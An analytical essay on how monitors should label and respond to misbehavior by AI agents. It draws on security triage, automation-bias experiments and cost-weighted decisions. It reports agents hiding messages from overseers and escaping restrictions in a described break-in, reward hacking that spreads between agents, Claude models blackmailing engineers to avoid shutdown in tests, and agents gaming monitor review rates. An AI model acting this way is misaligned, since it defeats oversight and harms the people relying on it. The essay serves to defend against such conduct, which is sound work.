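For years, US federal agencies had to sort security incidents into numbered categories when they reported them to US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team. Category 1 was unauthorized access, 2 was denial of service (overwhelming a system so nobody can use it), 3 was malicious code, 4 was improper usage, and 5 was scans and attempted access. Other categories covered exercises and incidents still under investigation.

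An incident's category set its reporting deadline. An agency had to report unauthorized access within an hour, but improper usage only weekly and scans only monthly. Staff therefore had to classify an incident before they knew how quickly to report it. The list of categories also mixed a result (access), a method (malicious code) and a state of knowledge (under investigation), so a virus that gave an intruder access fitted at least two categories with different deadlines.

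The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, dropped these categories from its incident handling guide in 2012. It explained that incidents can happen in countless ways, so writing step-by-step instructions for every type is impractical. NIST kept a list of common attack methods, such as email and removable media, as a starting point for more specific procedures, but warned that the list was not a definitive classification. It recommended deciding which incidents to handle first by their impact, meaning what the organization can no longer do, what happened to its information, and how hard recovery will be.

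US-CERT adopted the same approach in guidelines that took effect in October 2014. Agencies now had one hour to report any incident that might have compromised a system, whatever its type. The guidelines explained that the impact ratings would help US-CERT recognize significant incidents, the single deadline would give it a better picture of events across the government, and moving the analysis of causes to the closing phase would speed up the first notification. An agency could enter the attack method as "unknown" and correct it later.

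These were expected benefits, and the guidelines did not include measurements showing that reporting had become faster or better. The government kept categories of cause but stopped making people choose one during the first hour, for much the same reason that nuclear plants stopped making operators diagnose an accident before acting.

### What insider-threat programs separate

An AI agent with legitimate access resembles an employee more than an outside hacker. Programs that deal with *insider threats*, meaning harm from people an organization has trusted, commonly separate sabotage, theft of information, fraud and unintentional harm. The best-known evidence comes from the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has collected cases since 2001. Cappelli, Moore and Trzeciak (2012), in *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats*, drew on more than 700 of them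 and described different patterns for the three deliberate kinds:

| Kind | Typical insider in the cases | Typical course | Countermeasure that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A disgruntled technical employee with high-level access | Prepares a way in, then often attacks after leaving the job | Remove every route of access before a dismissal |
| Theft of information | A scientist, engineer, programmer or salesperson | Takes material from their own work shortly before or after resigning | Check downloads from the weeks around a resignation |
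| Fraud | A lower-level employee who needs money | Uses ordinary access repeatedly over a long period | Split duties between people; audit regularly |

The differences in timing are a good reason for separate categories. A check on downloads in an employee's last month might catch a theft, but it would probably miss a fraud that began years earlier. Cummings and colleagues (2012) studied 80 fraud cases in US financial services and found that an average of 32 months passed between the start of a fraud and its discovery.

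CERT researchers later studied unintentional harm separately. Their cases included information sent to the wrong person, employees who fell for phishing emails, and lost papers or equipment. Better defaults and encrypted laptops might reduce such harm, but watching for grievances would not.

This evidence supports using the split to plan defenses more than using it to judge a new alert. Most of the cases were serious enough to reach a court or the press, and investigators already knew how they had ended. An analyst who sees an employee copy 1,000 files doesn't know whether this is theft, a backup or part of the job. The cases also don't show how many employees resign after large downloads and steal nothing. Without that base rate, an analyst who knows the typical pattern of theft still can't estimate well how likely a particular download is to be theft.

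### From security alerts to AI agents

Reviewers of AI agents also encounter benign triggers. For example, a monitor may correctly report that an agent published code on a public site when the user had asked for exactly that. The reviewer should close this flag as "authorized" rather than "false alarm", because "authorized" means the monitor lacked information about permission, while "false alarm" means its report of what the agent did was wrong. Microsoft's experience suggests writing down this distinction before collecting thousands of labels.

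Monitors of AI agents have a large advantage over most security tools because they can often read the agent's instructions and everything it did, while a detection rule may see only a single command. In the address-lookup example, a monitor could check whether the agent had just collected customer records or was waiting for orders, and label the lookup as exfiltration or outside control accordingly. The same record would often show any permission the user had given.

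A full record will not remove all the disagreement that Virkud and colleagues found. The AI models that labeled AgentDoG's test set had whole trajectories to read and still had trouble agreeing on failure modes. Trajectories also leave out some facts about permission, such as whether a password in a shared folder was meant for everyone. The record can also be incomplete, as it was when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

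The bigger difference is that agents can be copies of one another. When two employees delete the wrong folder, they have probably made separate mistakes. But if an agent does it, every other agent running the same model with the same instructions may have the same fault, so one confirmed case is a reason to search the others.

The same fact makes careless exceptions more dangerous. Security teams handle repeated benign triggers by telling the system to ignore them. If a team tells its monitor to ignore a certain kind of outside connection because one agent had permission, thousands of copies could make the same kind of connection unnoticed. An exception should be limited to a specific task and destination, and should expire.

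Most warning signs from insider cases don't apply to AI agents, because an agent doesn't resign or fall into debt. But developers can run the same model through a task 1,000 times, which no employer could do with its staff. They can count how often it copies credentials and compare what it did beforehand in the runs where it copied them with what it did in the runs where it didn't. The runs without copying would supply the comparison group that the insider cases lack.

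Comparisons between companies will be harder. Two developers that each report 20 cases of sabotage a month may be counting different behavior, just as two security products put different labels on the same command. Before anyone uses the totals to decide whose agents are safer, the developers could exchange a few hundred transcripts and label them separately to check whether their labels match.

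## What happens when the category is wrong?

Two developers could agree on a label and both be wrong, and the damage would depend on the kind of mistake. If the agent that deleted a live folder did so deliberately and the monitor reports an honest error, the team restores the folder, clarifies the instruction and restarts an agent that may do more damage. If the agent made a mistake and the monitor reports sabotage, the team halts useful work and searches other runs for deliberate damage that never happened. It may also leave the confusing folder name in place, so the next agent makes the same mistake.

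A wrong label can also send a justified alarm to the wrong team. If an agent leaks a password and the monitor calls it reward hacking, the case goes to the people who write the tests, and the password keeps working while the case waits in their queue. If the agent instead made an honest error and the harm has already stopped, sending the case to the wrong team wastes little more than the time needed to forward it.

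### Weighing errors by their cost

A cost-weighted confusion matrix multiplies the count of each kind of error by the harm it does. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of runs whose true category is $i$ and whose label is $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is the cost of treating such a run according to its label, the total cost is

$$C = \sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\,c_{ij}$$

In this invented example, an "honest error" gets a routine ticket, "reward hacking" goes to the owner of the test, and "sabotage" gets a full investigation.

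| True category | Labeled honest error | Labeled reward hacking | Labeled sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Reward hacking | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Sabotage | 1,000 | 500 | 20 |

Suppose 1,000 flagged runs include 50 cases of sabotage. With perfect labels, the total is 1,000 units, all from the 50 investigations. The next table compares four monitors that each mislabel 20 runs, with each monitor making the same kind of error on all 20.

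| The monitor's 20 errors | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Honest errors labeled reward hacking | 98% | 1,040 |
| Honest errors labeled sabotage | 98% | 1,400 |
| Sabotage labeled reward hacking | 98% | 10,600 |
| Sabotage labeled honest error | 98% | 20,600 |

A monitor that labeled 100 honest errors as sabotage would be only 90% accurate, but its total penalty of 3,000 would still be far lower than those of the last two monitors.

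The published matrix for Microsoft's guided-response system shows the same effect with real counts. The system graded 220 attacks as harmless, which made up 36% of its 614 errors. If a missed attack counts ten times as much as a false alarm, and confusing the two harmless grades counts for nothing, those 220 attacks make up about 95% of the weighted error total.

Somebody has to choose these weights, and the weight for sabotage will be a guess. But using overall accuracy instead means weighting every error equally, which is almost certainly wrong here.

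### Pilots with the wrong diagnosis

The harm from a wrong label also depends on what people do with it, and an experiment with pilots measured this. Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can both cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift, but the two stalls require nearly opposite movements of the controls. A pilot who mistakes one kind for the other can easily make the stall worse.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine. The first group had no aid. The second had a "status" display that showed where the ice was, in effect a diagnosis. The third had a "command" display that showed pilots what to do. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), whose team included Sarter, report that each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator: eight with ice on the wings,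 eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. The aids were right 70% of the time.

Pilots did better with either display than with no aid when the display was accurate, and worse when it was inaccurate. Bragg and colleagues report stall rates of 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information, but they do not say whether the last two figures are for one display or both.

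If those rates stayed the same regardless of the aid's accuracy, an aid that was right 70% of the time would lead to stalls in about 39% of cases, which is worse than no aid. It would need to be right about 83% of the time to do as well as no aid. The calculation is rough, since pilots would probably trust a better aid more and so suffer more from its remaining errors. Monitors have fallen well short of 83% on most of the labels that researchers have tested.

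Wrong information did the most harm when it came as a command and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder therefore suggest that status displays may be better in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues see a case for commands when a pilot has to react at once, as in a stall. The harm from wrong commands is a reason for monitors of AI agents to keep the label separate from the instruction. A reviewer can more easily disagree with "Probably an honest error" than with "restore the folder and close the case".

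### Wrong reassurance and wrong alarms

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it, acting on incorrect advice and overlooking problems that the system did not flag. A monitor that labels sabotage as an honest error could cause both, because the label is incorrect advice and gives the reviewer a reason not to investigate.

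Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested this on 167 professional security analysts. Each sorted 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw the verdict of Microsoft's AI agent with a short rationale, a second worked without AI, and a third had its emails sorted by the AI without knowing it. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and a malicious email was worth four times as many points as a harmless one.

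The agent had made no errors on these emails, so Bono created some. In every queue, one malicious email had the verdict "not malicious" and one harmless email had the verdict "malicious", each with a plausible rationale.

| Email | Result measured | With the AI's label | Without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, wrongly labeled "not malicious" | Analyst missed it | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, wrongly labeled "malicious" | Analyst called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
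| Harmless, correctly labeled | Analyst cleared it | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, correctly labeled | Analyst caught it | 88% | 82% |

The false reassurance nearly tripled the share of analysts who missed the attack. The false alarm made no statistically significant difference, but each analyst saw only one such email, so the trial could easily have missed an effect of 20 percentage points.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which radiologists reacted similarly. Ten radiologists examined 60 mammograms, first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. For healthy patients in whom the AI had marked something suspicious, they correctly gave the all-clear more often with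 the AI (39%) than without it (21%). Both changes would also appear if the radiologists had simply become less willing to report cancer in the second round, so this experiment is weaker evidence of the asymmetry than Bono's.

AI reviewers can have the same weakness. AI models filter and summarize most flags before a person sees them, so the first monitor's mistaken label can mislead the next model. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked AI models to look for security flaws in 916 pairs of software functions, each pair made up of a vulnerable version and its repaired one. They also gave the models notes from a code-analysis program. Some notes wrongly marked a missing safety check as present, and others marked an existing check as missing.

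When given false reassurance, the model deepseek-chat found 64% of the flaws, compared with 75% when given true notes about the same operations. Four of seven other models lost 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired code from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the check and found it.

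Liu and Gao also tested whether false reassurances are harder to disprove than false alarms. In ordinary reviews, deepseek-chat disputed a false alarm in 80% of its answers and a false reassurance in only 28%. When they asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false reassurances. So it could recognize most false reassurances but usually didn't check them in ordinary reviews. Another model, qwen-plus, disputed false reassurances slightly more often than false alarms, though in a later test it too missed more flaws when the notes were reassuring.

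### Is a wrong label worse than no label?

In these experiments with people, a wrong reassuring label was worse than no label. Misleading advice was also worse than no advice in some medical studies. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one in which an AI model diagnosed pneumonia from irrelevant features such as bone density. According to *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy*, the 457 clinicians in the study chose among three possible causes of respiratory failure and were right 73% of the time on their own. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points and the biased one lowered it by 11.3, so one biased prediction undid the benefit of about four standard ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites another study, of 223 health professionals, in which incorrect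 AI advice also made participants less accurate than they were without AI.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a frequently cited experiment, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These drops combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the loss of help from correct ones, so the experiment can't show how much harm a wrong category does on its own. It does show that experience protects people only partly.

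The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not had experts do tasks from their own field, while five of the nine that did used online workers with little reason to be careful. Expertise and incentives may not be enough to protect professional reviewers, though, because Bono's participants were also professionals, doing familiar work for performance pay.

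Even so, a team might rationally accept some wrong labels to get the right ones. Each queue in Bono's trial had 20 emails labeled "not malicious", of which one was an attack. With the labels, analysts wrongly reported about four fewer harmless emails per queue (19 × 21 percentage points) than without them, but missed 0.29 more attacks. The labels were therefore worth having only if a missed attack does less harm than about 14 false alarms. That may be true of an ordinary phishing email, but it is hard to believe of an agent that sabotages a safety test.

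Practitioners appear to share this concern. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), security staff ranked overreliance on language models above hallucinations as a concern, and their main worry was that a trusted model would miss an attack.

An agent with bad aims has reason to make its conduct look like a mistake, so a label of "honest error" must not end scrutiny. The label can move a case down the queue or shorten its first review, but the team should keep the evidence and let people reopen the case.

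Bono recommends that analysts stop reading emails that the agent calls harmless, because analysts in the trial mostly agreed with the agent about those emails. Microsoft's product already works this way, and it saves a lot of time. But when the agent wrongly called an attack harmless, 54% of the analysts who saw that label still caught the attack, as did 83% of those who didn't see it. Under Bono's recommendation, no analyst would catch it. For serious cases, these results support hiding the label from some reviewers more than they support closing the cases unread.

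### The likeliest label and the best response

A monitor might assign a run an 80% probability of honest error, 15% of reward hacking and 5% of sabotage. If it reported only the most likely label, "honest error", a team that matched responses to labels would open a routine ticket.

With the same costs as before, compare the ticket with a full investigation:

| Response | Honest error (80%) | Reward hacking (15%) | Sabotage (5%) | Average cost |
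|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine ticket | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 51.5 |
| Full investigation | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The investigation is the better choice, although four times out of five it will find an honest error. In general, the team should choose the response $a$ with the lowest expected cost,

$$\sum_i p_i\,c(a,i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of category $i$ and $c(a,i)$ is the cost of response $a$ if that category is correct. Sending the run to the owner of the test, at the costs in the first table, would average 26.6, so the investigation still wins.

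The conclusion doesn't depend on an exact estimate of the loss from missed sabotage. At these probabilities, the investigation has a lower expected loss than the ticket whenever missed sabotage causes a loss above 370. If that loss is 1,000 and the probability of reward hacking stays at 15%, the investigation has the lower expected loss once the probability of sabotage exceeds about 1.9%.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply the same rule to security alerts with only two options, escalating an alert or closing it. If a missed attack costs $C_{FN}$ and a false alarm costs $C_{FP}$, a team should escalate when the probability of an attack is at least

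$$t^* = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm when the probability of an attack exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, instead of the usual 50%. In a simulation on recorded network traffic, one type of classifier missed 23,693 attacks at the 50% threshold. With adjusted probabilities and the lower threshold, it missed 2,286, while false alarms rose from 12,959 to 20,396. Counting each miss as ten false alarms, the total fell from 249,889 to 43,256. No analysts took part, so the simulation doesn't measure how the roughly 7,400 extra false alarms would affect the people reading them. It also changed the probabilities and the threshold together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

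A team may also have too few investigators to follow the rule. If most flagged runs have a 5% chance of sabotage, the team would have to investigate nearly all of them. It can instead rank the runs by how much an investigation is expected to save (31.5 units in the example) and start with the highest.

### Can the probabilities be trusted?

The rule needs the monitor's probabilities to be *calibrated*. For example, about 5% of the runs to which it gives a 5% chance of sabotage should turn out to be sabotage. Developers can often improve calibration without retraining the monitor, by comparing its past probabilities with confirmed outcomes and adjusting new ones accordingly.

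This is difficult for rare categories. If a monitor gives each of 200 runs a 5% chance of sabotage, about 10 should be sabotage, but the count could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 16 by chance. Someone would have to investigate all 200 thoroughly to get even this rough check, and some would stay undecided because the record doesn't show what the agent intended. The adjustment may also stop working when a new model or a new kind of task changes how common sabotage is.

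Showing a probability to a reviewer may not help much either. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people who saw how confident an automated aid was used its advice no more accurately than people who did not. The Berlin experiments with graded alarms had more positive results, perhaps because participants were busy with a second task and had less time to check the advice. It seems safer for software to apply the expected-cost rule and recommend a response than to display "5% sabotage" and leave a tired reviewer to work out what it implies.

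### Reporting several possible labels

A monitor could instead report every category that remains plausible. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for building such sets so that they contain the true category at a stated rate, called the coverage rate. To get 95% coverage, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Collect past runs with confirmed categories that played no part in the monitor's training, say 999 of them.
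2. For each run, note the probability that the monitor gave to the *true* category.
3. Sort these probabilities from lowest to highest and take the 50th as the cutoff. (For $n$ runs and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, it is number $\alpha(n+1)$ in the list, rounded down.)
4. For a new run, report every category whose probability is at or above the cutoff.

If new runs come from the same mix as the old ones, the set will contain the true category at least 95% of the time on average. This holds even if the monitor's probabilities aren't calibrated, but poor probabilities make the sets larger.

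That guarantee can fail to protect against the most harmful error. If the cutoff came out at 10%, the run in the example would get the set "honest error or reward hacking", which leaves out sabotage. Sabotage accounts for 50 of the 51.5 units of average loss from a routine ticket, so a responder who took the set at face value would estimate the loss at only about 1.6 and choose the ticket. And if fewer than 5% of all runs are sabotage, a monitor could leave sabotage out of every set and still reach 95% coverage.

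The remedy is to calculate a separate cutoff for each category, so that at least 95% of true sabotage cases have "sabotage" in their set. This takes at least 19 confirmed cases of sabotage, or 99 for a coverage rate of 99%. With only the minimum number of cases, the cutoff is the lowest probability that the monitor gave to any of them, so one odd case can put "sabotage" in nearly every set. Most developers would have to use staged examples, and the guarantee would then hold only for sabotage that resembles those examples.

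People may also handle a list badly. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 cases, either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The list contained the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, and its first entry was right in 65%. But when the first entry was wrong, radiologists still chose it 63% to 80% of the time, whereas those shown a single wrong diagnosis followed it 25% to 31% of the time. Part of this gap may reflect harder cases, because the list's first entry and the single diagnosis were not always wrong on the same ones. The radiologists also weren't told how often the lists contained the right diagnosis. Still, offering alternatives did not make them more skeptical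 of the first entry. A monitor's report could put the most harmful plausible category first, or leave the categories unranked.

### Falling back to a broader category

With nested categories, a monitor can use a broader label when no narrow one is probable enough. For the deleted folder, it could report "destroyed data" instead of "honest error", and responders would still know what to contain and restore.

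How well this works depends on how the developer groups the categories. If the developer first separates accidental from deliberate conduct, reward hacking and sabotage combine into "deliberate" at 20%, and honest error still ranks first at 80%. Grouping by the act avoids this, because mistaken and malicious deletions then belong to the same broad category.

The fallback also needs a threshold, which should depend on the consequences of using the wrong category or the broad one. The 80% label would stand if the threshold were 75%, but the broad category would replace it if the threshold were 90%. The team also needs a procedure for the broad category. Without one for "destroyed data, cause unclear", whoever picks up the case will probably guess a cause and follow the procedure for that.

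### Evidence for the label

A reviewer can check a label more easily if the monitor cites the commands or messages that support it. Experiments have had mixed results on how much this helps. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more than those who saw only its diagnosis. But GPT-4 was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three output formats tested, the reasoning had no significant advantage.

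Healthcare Dive reports that explanations in the pneumonia study recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, not a significant improvement. Highlighted areas of an X-ray showed that the model was using the wrong features, yet some clinicians accepted its diagnosis. Analysts in Bono's trial also still missed attacks when given false rationales, perhaps because the rationales were written to fit the email and did not obviously contradict it.

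Evidence probably helps most when somebody has to check it. Liu and Gao tried several ways to make AI reviewers more skeptical. Rewording reassuring notes as claims to verify worked well at first, but the improvement mostly disappeared on new code. It worked better to check each note against the code in a separate request, then show the reviewer which notes the code contradicted. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection of flaws under false reassurance from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. The gain for qwen-plus was half as large and not statistically significant. During development, telling the reviewer that a note was false also helped more than silently removing it.

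A pipeline for AI agents could copy this arrangement. If the first monitor labels a deletion an honest error because "the agent believed the folder was a test folder", a second request could have a model search the trajectory for anything the agent had read that contradicted that belief.

### Hiding the label at first

Reviewers could also judge a run before they see the label, but there is only weak evidence that this reduces overreliance if they see the label afterwards and can change their answer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists followed manipulated AI advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first. When they saw it only after their own reading, they still changed their answer to match it in 33.9%. Heat maps showing where the AI had found something cut both rates by about half, a more favorable result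 for explanations than that of the pneumonia study. Liu and Gao found that having AI models judge the code before seeing the notes only slightly reduced false reassurance.

A reviewer's first judgment is more useful if the team records it and doesn't let the reviewer overwrite it. If the reviewer suspects sabotage and the monitor's label is "honest error", a second person could decide between the two judgments without knowing which came from the monitor. This takes more time, and hiding the label altogether gives up its benefits. In Bono's trial, analysts without labels wrongly reported 35% of harmless emails, compared with 14% for analysts with correct labels. A team might therefore hide labels only for runs where missed sabotage would be especially harmful, such as those that changed security controls or safety tests.

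### Random audits of mild cases

To test whether the mild label is reliable, the team audits a random sample of runs labeled "honest error", giving each a full review as if it had no label. In the earlier triage example, 892 runs a week had this label and one of them was sabotage. Auditing 5% of them means about 45 full reviews a week. If reviewers recognize sabotage when they see it, the audit has only a 5% chance of catching that week's case, but a 93% chance of catching at least one such case within a year. Audits are therefore much better at showing that the label is unreliable than at stopping any particular agent. When an audit does find sabotage, the team should search past runs with the same label for more.

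A team can audit dangerous work more heavily, for example by reviewing half of the runs that touched safety tests and 2% of the rest. To estimate how much sabotage the label hides, it then has to count each case found in the 2% group as about 50 cases and each case found in the other group as two. Every run should have some chance of being reviewed, because the team can learn nothing about a group it never samples.

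The reviewers should not know which runs are audits or how the monitor labeled them, or the audit will repeat the monitor's labeling mistakes. If reviewers can't tell from a full review whether the agent acted deliberately, the team can rerun the case with one fact changed, or count it as undecided rather than as an honest error.

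## Can categories guide defenses that adapt?

A confirmed case of misbehavior can change the defenses that later agents face. Software can respond within seconds, a developer can alter permissions or review rates for the rest of a deployment, and over weeks engineers can repair the prompts, test environments or training that led to the behavior. An alarm alone can trigger any of these responses, so a category can at most help people choose what to change.

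| Time scale | What an alarm supports | What a category adds | What a wrong category could trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Stopping the agent or holding back its output | An extra step, such as canceling a credential after exfiltration | A leak labeled reward hacking: the system rejects the agent's work but leaves the password active |
| Rest of the deployment | Closer watch on this agent | Which permission to tighten, and for which other agents | Sabotage labeled honest error: the team clarifies an instruction and reviews similar runs less often |
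| Weeks | A reason to investigate | Which tests, prompts or training data to examine first | A weak test labeled as a fault in the model: engineers retrain the model and keep the test |

OpenAI's monitors look for named categories of misbehavior, including deception, reward hacking, exfiltration and sabotage, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published after the July 2026 break-in. But severity determines whether OpenAI contains a problem immediately, corrects it during training or waits until the next training run. The category matters later, when OpenAI chooses a remedy.

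### Automatic responses

Current automatic defenses, such as Claude Code's auto mode, mostly work without categories. *AgentDoG 1.5* presents a guard that holds back an agent's final reply until the paper's monitor has read the whole run. In 260 test cases that could expose an agent's hidden instructions, the guard cut the share of unsafe replies from 42% to 27%. It used only the monitor's verdict of "safe" or "unsafe", and it could not undo the agent's earlier actions.

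If software does act on categories this quickly, a sensible rule is that labels can add steps to the default response but never remove them. For example, every serious alarm would stop the agent, and the label "exfiltration" would also revoke its credentials. A wrong label could then add an unnecessary step or leave out a needed one, but the agent would still stop.

### Changing permissions and review rates

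OpenAI's July incident shows how a narrow diagnosis can leave the main problem in place. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that agents had turned an internal service for distributing software packages into a message board, where they shared ways around their restrictions. Their activity crashed the service on July 4. The security team treated the crash as a security incident. It blocked a route to administrator rights, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. By July 8, agents had created a new one by hiding messages in directory names, and they went on to break into Hugging Face.

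The leaders handling the incident did not know how important the message board was, although another team had seen an agent using it in late May. The label "unauthorized communication between agents" would have directed attention to the board, but here too a plain description would have helped at least as much.

Defenses can also use categories to change how often people review certain cases. In *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021), software learned from operators' past inspections which categories of security alert to make less noticeable. In simulations of attackers who flood operators with decoys, this reduced the risk by as much as 20%.

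An AI agent, or someone manipulating it, could exploit such a system by producing many harmless flags in one category until reviewers saw fewer flags from that category. Review rates can also distort the evidence used to set them. If two groups of agents misbehave equally often but people review one group ten times as much, they will find about ten times as many cases in that group. A system that adjusts review rates by the number of cases found would then send even more reviews there.

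### When cheating spreads

Sometimes a defense has to cover agents that haven't misbehaved yet. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Agents also received instructions not to work around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Agents that cheated made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

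Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared file containing their teammates' code submissions from the previous round, each marked "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When the file marked the cheat as accepted, 96% copied it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater cut this to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats still cheated.

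One explanation is that acceptance looks like permission. Another is that the file shows agents a method that works, which a rejection doesn't remove.

Stopping only the offender would leave its code in the shared file and in the context of every agent that had read it. This matters because, after seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem even though the shared file was now empty, compared with 32% of agents whose file had been empty from the start. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time.

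These results favor isolating the exposed agents, removing the cheat from the file, and restarting them without their old context. This is an inference, because Vaid did not test isolation and left the removal of rejected cheats to future research.

Here the category, unlike an alarm, indicates that other agents may copy what the offender wrote. If the monitor labels reward hacking as an honest error, the system may restart the offender and leave the cheat where other agents can find it. The system may also interrupt a whole team unnecessarily if the monitor labels an honest error as reward hacking.

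Isolation has to happen quickly. In some of Vaid's networks, 256 agents sat on a grid and each saw the code of six neighbors. On such a grid, six agents are within one step of a cheater, 18 within two and 36 within three. If a cheat can spread one step per round, waiting two more rounds raises the number of agents to isolate from six to 36.

Even quick isolation would have missed much of the cheating. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on one problem, about 21 agents per network cheated in the first round after Vaid planted a cheater with only six neighbors, so some agents cheated before any neighbor had. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none did with an empty file, which suggests that seeing honest work fail led some agents to cheat. Repairing the test would have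 removed the reason to cheat for all of them.

The right size of the isolated group also depends on the task and the model. On another problem, none of the 3,055 submissions in the networks involved cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Other evidence confirms that reward hacking can spread through shared work. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that reward hacking passes between agents through code, shared memory and written plans. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a shared library that automatically stored every accepted proof, including fraudulent ones that other agents then found.

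But other misbehavior spreads between agents too, not just reward hacking. During the Hugging Face break-in, agents shared stolen credentials, and one agent that had doubts about attacking the company continued after another posted "GO". A monitor could therefore report which agents read the offender's output, whatever the category of misbehavior. That would show more directly than the label "reward hacking" which agents to isolate.

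### Does a better diagnosis lead to a better repair?

Anthropic had a clear description of one failure and still found that the obvious repair was too narrow. In fictional dilemmas, some Claude models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed people for crimes. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the test, using examples in which the model behaved well. They then tried other training data:

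| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behavior | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better reasons for the good behavior | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples of that improved kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

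(Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes.)

Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test reduced misbehavior on the test but not in separate automated audits. Training on advice data carried over better, even though in those examples the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior in an older version of Anthropic's audit, and its training used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of similar dilemmas.

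Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. The same gap could lead to blackmail in one situation and sabotage in another, so training against blackmail alone could stop the blackmail without closing the gap. It could also make the blackmail test less useful, because the model would pass it while still misbehaving elsewhere. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found that broad training matters. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which description of intended behavior they had been trained on beforehand.

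Narrow repairs still make sense for narrow problems. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, consider direct training reasonable when a model is vulnerable to a specific jailbreak. They also don't claim that their broader methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. The reward hacking category is useful because it points engineers to the tests.

Categories may be more useful for checking a repair than for choosing its training data. After training a model against blackmail, a developer could test it for sabotage and exfiltration, using cases unlike any in the training data. If only blackmail became less common, the repair was probably too narrow.

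A correct category can also leave out detail that engineers need. OpenAI identified reward hacking as one cause of the Hugging Face incident, but it also found that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now rewarding models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. It might not have thought to do this if it had known only that agents were cheating.

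### Filtering training data

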